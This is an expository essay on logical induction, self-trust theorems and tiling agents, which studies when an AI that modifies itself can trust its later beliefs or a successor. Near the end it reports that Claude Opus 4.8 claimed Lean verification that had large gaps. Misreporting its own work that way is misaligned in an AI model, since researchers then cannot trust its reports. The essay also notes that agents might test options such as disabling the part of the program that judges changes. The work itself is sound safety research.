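An agent that examines its foundations should use every tool it has to judge the result. Both views also leave the designer to decide whether the agent can change this rule. Protecting the rule, as Lenat protected a small part of EURISKO's code, may let the agent recover after a bad rewrite. But the agent then can't revise the rule, even if it turns out to be badly written.

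### Prices for unproved statements

A reasoner can learn about mathematics from experience, just as it can learn about the physical world. The output of a known program is a logical fact that a reasoner could work out without observing the outside world, but it may not have time to run the program. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, contrasts two kinds of agent in this situation. One relies on proof, and either finds a proof within its time limit or doesn't. The other assigns something like probabilities to unproved statements, so it can still act sensibly when its search fails.

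Ordinary probability theory does not allow a perfect reasoner to be uncertain about mathematical statements. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7. A true mathematical statement follows from any other, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950.

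*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a partial solution based on a stock market. As a slow process proves one theorem after another, the reasoner sets a price each day for statements that the process hasn't yet settled. A share in a statement pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%.

The traders in this market are computer programs. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the market if, across all outcomes consistent with the theorems proved so far, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

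Suppose on day n the reasoner has to assign a probability to the statement "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7". By day 100 this is digit number 10¹⁰⁰, far beyond the reach of any computer. No one knows an efficient way to predict such digits, and about a tenth of them seem to be 7s.

If the reasoner keeps pricing these shares at 15 cents, a trader can profit by selling them. It gains 15 cents on about nine bets out of ten and loses 85 cents on the other, for an average gain of 5 cents. To keep its possible losses limited, it waits for the slow process to settle old bets before it makes new ones. After 1,000 settled bets it has gained about $50, and it can go on forever. A logical inductor's price therefore has to approach 10 cents, even though it can't work out any of the digits in time.

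Beliefs can also approach certainty before they are proved. Suppose that a chess program's old scoring routine and a faster replacement agree on every position in an endless list, where each position takes much longer to evaluate than the one before. A trader that buys the statement "the routines agree on position n" whenever it costs less than 99 cents will always gain. The price therefore rises towards $1, even if checking position n takes vastly longer than n days.

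The guarantee doesn't need the i.i.d. assumption behind a match of 1,000 games, or any other assumption that the truths follow a regular pattern. The inductor will eventually learn any pattern that an efficient program can use. But the price would also approach $1 if the routines disagreed on ten of the positions, because a trader can lose ten times and still gain without limit. The inductor could therefore be almost certain that the routines agree on a position where they don't, even if that rare position is the one that matters.

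An anti-inductive reasoner would fail the test, because a trader could make money forever by betting that its failures will continue. The test doesn't quite break Yudkowsky's circle, since people chose it and the reasoner might not care about failing it. But it gives designers an exact standard for the starting rule.

### How to build a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. It simulates the traders, adding more each day, and gives each a limited budget. It then combines their orders into one and looks for prices at which the combined order can't gain more than a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the traders must change their orders smoothly as prices change. If the combined order is to buy a statement, the algorithm can raise the price until the demand disappears or the price reaches $1, where buying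 can't bring a gain.

The permitted gain halves each day, so the total gain is limited (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1). Each trader has a fixed share of the combined order, so no trader can gain without limit either.

The method is too slow to use in practice because the algorithm eventually has to run every efficient trader. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

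### Why an inductor trusts its later beliefs

Suppose the inductor considers a statement φ on day n and asks what it will think on some later day, f(n), such as day 10n. The self-trust theorem is roughly

Pₙ(φ, given that P_f(n)(φ) > p) ≳ p

Here Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n, and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". If the inductor supposes that its later probability for φ will be above p, its current probability for φ on that supposition is at least about p. For example, if it supposes that it will later be 90% sure of Goldbach's conjecture, it should now be about 90% sure on that supposition.

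Traders could exploit an inductor that kept undervaluing its own later opinions. Suppose the inductor sold φ for 70 cents on the condition that its price on day f(n) exceeds 90 cents, with a refund if it doesn't. A trader could buy on those terms, wait until then and sell at the higher price, gaining more than 20 cents each time the condition held, without ever finding out whether φ was true.

By the same reasoning, today's price roughly equals the price the inductor expects later. The inductor's probability for a statement φ is therefore approximately a martingale, like the gambler's fortune in Steinhardt's proposal. But it tracks only what the inductor believes about φ, so unlike Steinhardt's measure of quality, it doesn't reach zero when there is a catastrophe.

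The exact theorem is slightly weaker than the rough version, for a reason given in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory. The inductor can refer to its later prices only with limited precision. Let w be 0 if the later price is p or less, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and in proportion between the two, for some small δ. The theorem is then

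expected value of (w × truth of φ) ≳ p × expected value of w

where the truth of φ is 1 or 0, and both expectations are the inductor's own on day n.

The sharp version fails when φ is the statement "on day f(n), the price of φ will be at most 50 cents". If the later price is above 50 cents, φ is false. Someone who supposes that the price will be above 50 cents should therefore give φ a probability of zero, but the sharp version requires at least 50%. The softened condition avoids this problem because the later price of φ settles very close to 50 cents, so w and both sides of the formula are close to zero.

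### Why Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this

The Löbian obstacle affects agents that have to prove their own reasoning reliable. The inductor instead puts a high price on the reliability of its later beliefs, based on how similar bets have turned out, without ever proving it. It also allows for an error that shrinks but may never reach zero. This margin lets it handle self-referential statements like the one about 50 cents, which would produce a contradiction in a system that demanded certainty.

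Gödel's result still holds, so the inductor can't prove that the theory behind its theorems is consistent. But it learns to expect that no proof below a given length reaches a contradiction, even when that length grows as fast as any computable function. This trust is limited because each statement covers only a finite number of proofs, so an agent gets no guarantee about all proofs at once.

### What self-trust leaves out

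All these results describe long-run behavior. If someone replaced the inductor's prices for the first billion days with nonsense, it would still count as a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount in a billion days. The criterion therefore implies nothing about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the known bounds on the speed of learning as poor. An agent about to modify itself on day 1,000 can't use the theorem to work out how much to trust its beliefs about day 10,000.

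The self-trust theorem also applies only to a fixed, mathematically defined procedure. The inductor learns to trust what that procedure will calculate later. It has no such reason to trust what its computer later displays, because a hardware fault might have corrupted the calculation. A successor with a rewritten procedure is a different reasoner, so the theorem doesn't show that an inductor should approve of it.

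Finally, the inductor has beliefs but no goals, and it takes no actions. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that covers everything with smiling faces. Such an AI could have good reason to trust its later beliefs, so a theory of self-modification also has to cover how an agent chooses.

### Learning which choices pay

In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach to choices with a theory of boundedly rational inductive agents. In each round, the agent picks one of a set of options and estimates the reward it will get. Hypotheses replace the traders, and each is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a certain reward.

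The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher value than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations in some rounds. The agent may disregard the hypothesis only if the results of those tests fall further and further short of the predictions, without limit.

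Suppose a chess program decides before each game whether to use its old search routine or a new one. It expects to score 0.50 points per game with the old routine. One hypothesis recommends the new routine and predicts at least 0.60. If the new routine really averages 0.62, test games will confirm the prediction, and the program has to raise its own estimate to at least 0.60. Since it can't overestimate forever, it then has to score that much, which it can do by using the new routine. If the new routine averages only 0.55, the hypothesis will be about 50 points short after 1,000 test games, and the program can disregard it. A hypothesis that predicts at least 0.54 would still pass the tests and beat the 0.50 expected from the old routine.

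The program needs no axioms about its opponents and no proof that the new routine is better. The same method works for bets on mathematics. Suppose an agent can choose between 5 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a distant digit of π is a 7. It will learn to take the ticket, because such tickets pay about 10 cents on average.

The method depends on repeated trials. The agent tests every efficient hypothesis an unlimited number of times, even one that recommends deleting the backup copies or disabling the part of the program that judges changes. If one of these tests is fatal, the agent learns nothing from it.

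Testing risky options less and less often doesn't make an agent safe. If an agent tests a risky option only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it will run 1,000 tests in a million days, or one on 0.1% of the days. But if each test has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The share of days spent testing shrinks toward zero, but the number of tests keeps growing, so the chance of survival also falls toward zero. An agent that might suffer irreversible failures needs another way to exclude the worst options before it tries them, such as a proof, a critic or a rule supplied by its designers.

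### Agents with no preference for changing themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025; cited in later work as DHR25) ask when an agent that could change its later decisions would choose not to. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self. Their work is the probabilistic version of the search for tiling agents. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

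Agents that follow the usual theories of rational choice don't always trust themselves in this sense. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent of the usual kind refuses. If it could foresee this, it would rewrite itself before the toss into an agent that pays.

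Updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, removes this reason for self-modification. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays the $10 without rewriting itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole plan at once, with a response for every situation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves self-modification, provided that rewards depend only on behaviour. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that produces the same behaviour without the rewriting, so the two are equally good. The assumption excludes, for example, a world where a program earns less reward because it is written in C++.

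They don't find this result satisfying, because an agent that has already planned everything has no unpredictable successor to trust. A more realistic agent makes each decision when it comes up, but its decisions may then be poorly coordinated. Suppose it has to press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to its other press being red, then red is worth $5q and green is worth $10(1 − q). It will press red if q is above ⅔, and may end up with $5 when it could have had $10. An agent that foresaw this would want to modify itself.

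Demski and colleagues prove a second kind of result for agents that decide one step at a time, on the assumption that problems like this don't arise. The agent doesn't have to know what it will do later, only that it will follow the same decision rule. But the assumptions are strong:

- A self-modification can fix the agent's response to only one situation, and can't force further modifications.
- Rewriting itself to give a certain response is worth exactly as much as giving that response anyway.
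- The agent expects its separate decisions to fit together.
- The agent's estimate of how good its best choice will be is at least as high as the true maximum, even though it doesn't yet know which choice that is.

They compare the last assumption to a chess player knowing how good their next move will be before finding it. This assumption comes close to requiring that the system can predict its successor, a requirement the theorem was supposed to avoid.

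The theorems also concern stability rather than improvement. The agents in them calculate expected values perfectly, so they would gain nothing from a faster search or a better way of weighing evidence. Even then, the theorems show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to change itself, and it might still do so out of indifference. This makes the work more relevant to preserving goals than to deciding which improvements to accept.

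### Adding limited reasoners

A more useful theorem would cover agents that can't calculate everything, and the obvious step is to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction. Demski and colleagues explain that this is difficult because an updateless agent acts on the beliefs it started with, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

In some problems an updateless agent can use what it has learned. Suppose the coin in the earlier example is biased and the agent sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in a similar way, but they don't yet know what should count as an observation when an agent learns something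 just by thinking longer.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned online manuscript with no sign of peer review, instead allows the agent to be wrong by some amount ε about how good its best choice will be. The manuscript shows that this error does not grow through the steps of the proof in DHR25, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. It then uses a boundedly rational inductive agent, whose errors shrink as it learns, and concludes that the agent's average preference for modifying itself falls to zero.

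A long-run average error of zero is a weak guarantee when one mistake can be permanent. If an agent badly overvalued some self-modification on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, its average error would still fall to zero, since only 1,000 of the first million days would be bad ones. On any of those bad days, it might make a change it could never reverse.

The manuscript addresses the danger of testing self-modifications. If a rewrite is worth exactly as much as the behaviour it produces, the agent can test the behaviour without changing its code. A chess program could play a new opening for a while instead of rewriting itself to play it always. This avoids one kind of irreversible step, but it doesn't help if the behaviour itself is dangerous. Demski and colleagues make the related point that no agent can learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never reaches a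 time when it has seen all the consequences.

Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) describes a further step, his 2025 paper *Communication & Trust*. DHR25 treats self-modification as a separate class of action with known, certain effects. In *Communication & Trust*, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's thinking. This is closer to the situation of a physical system, which might damage its own computer while doing something else. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement.

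Few people work on these questions. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else from the earlier research on tiling who was still pursuing it. In a comment on the post, he said he had lost interest in approaches built around Löb's theorem. He thought results based on probability could be strong enough and have solutions that looked less suspicious. He also preferred proving that a whole system has some safety property to having the system prove that each of its actions is safe.

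### When one reasoner should defer to another

The manuscript's theorems assume that the successor uses the same inductor as its predecessor. A system that rewrites the way it reasons produces a successor with different beliefs, and the predecessor has to decide whether to defer to them. People face the same decision with an AI that has thought about a problem for longer than they have. The page *Abram Demski*, from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a plan to study both cases with two logical inductors. One represents the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI, and the aim is to find out when one should trust the other.

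Philosophers have studied a condition for deference that has the same form as the self-trust theorem. One reasoner fully trusts another if, for any quantity X and any number t,

my expected value of X, given that your estimate of X is at least t, is at least t

A reasoner who meets this condition is willing to let the other one make its choices. The condition fails if the other reasoner is overconfident. Suppose only 60% of the changes that an AI rates as 90% likely to be safe turn out to be safe. Its user can still make use of its opinions by reading "90%" as "60%", but shouldn't let it decide.

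A track record can reveal overconfidence only where someone eventually finds out the answers. Two logical inductors that learn from the same theorems will end up agreeing about everything those theorems settle. But for a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute, one might converge to a probability of 30% and the other to 80%, and no trader could exploit either. On such a statement, neither has reason to trust the other more for having thought longer. Whether a goal is the right one may be a question of this kind, so an AI could earn a great deal of trust on factual questions without giving anyone reason to trust its judgment about goals.

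In July 2026 Demski released a collection of results about trust between inductors, from work with Anson Berns. Language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had generated most of it. Demski had asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but he hadn't yet read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. He and Berns had found several large gaps between what Claude claimed and what had been verified in Lean, and Demski expected more. He was still working to understand the results himself and advised readers to treat them with caution.

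He also listed ways the model is unrealistic. For example, it ignores self-fulfilling predictions. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to judge whether a pair of idealized inductors is a good enough model of people and AI.
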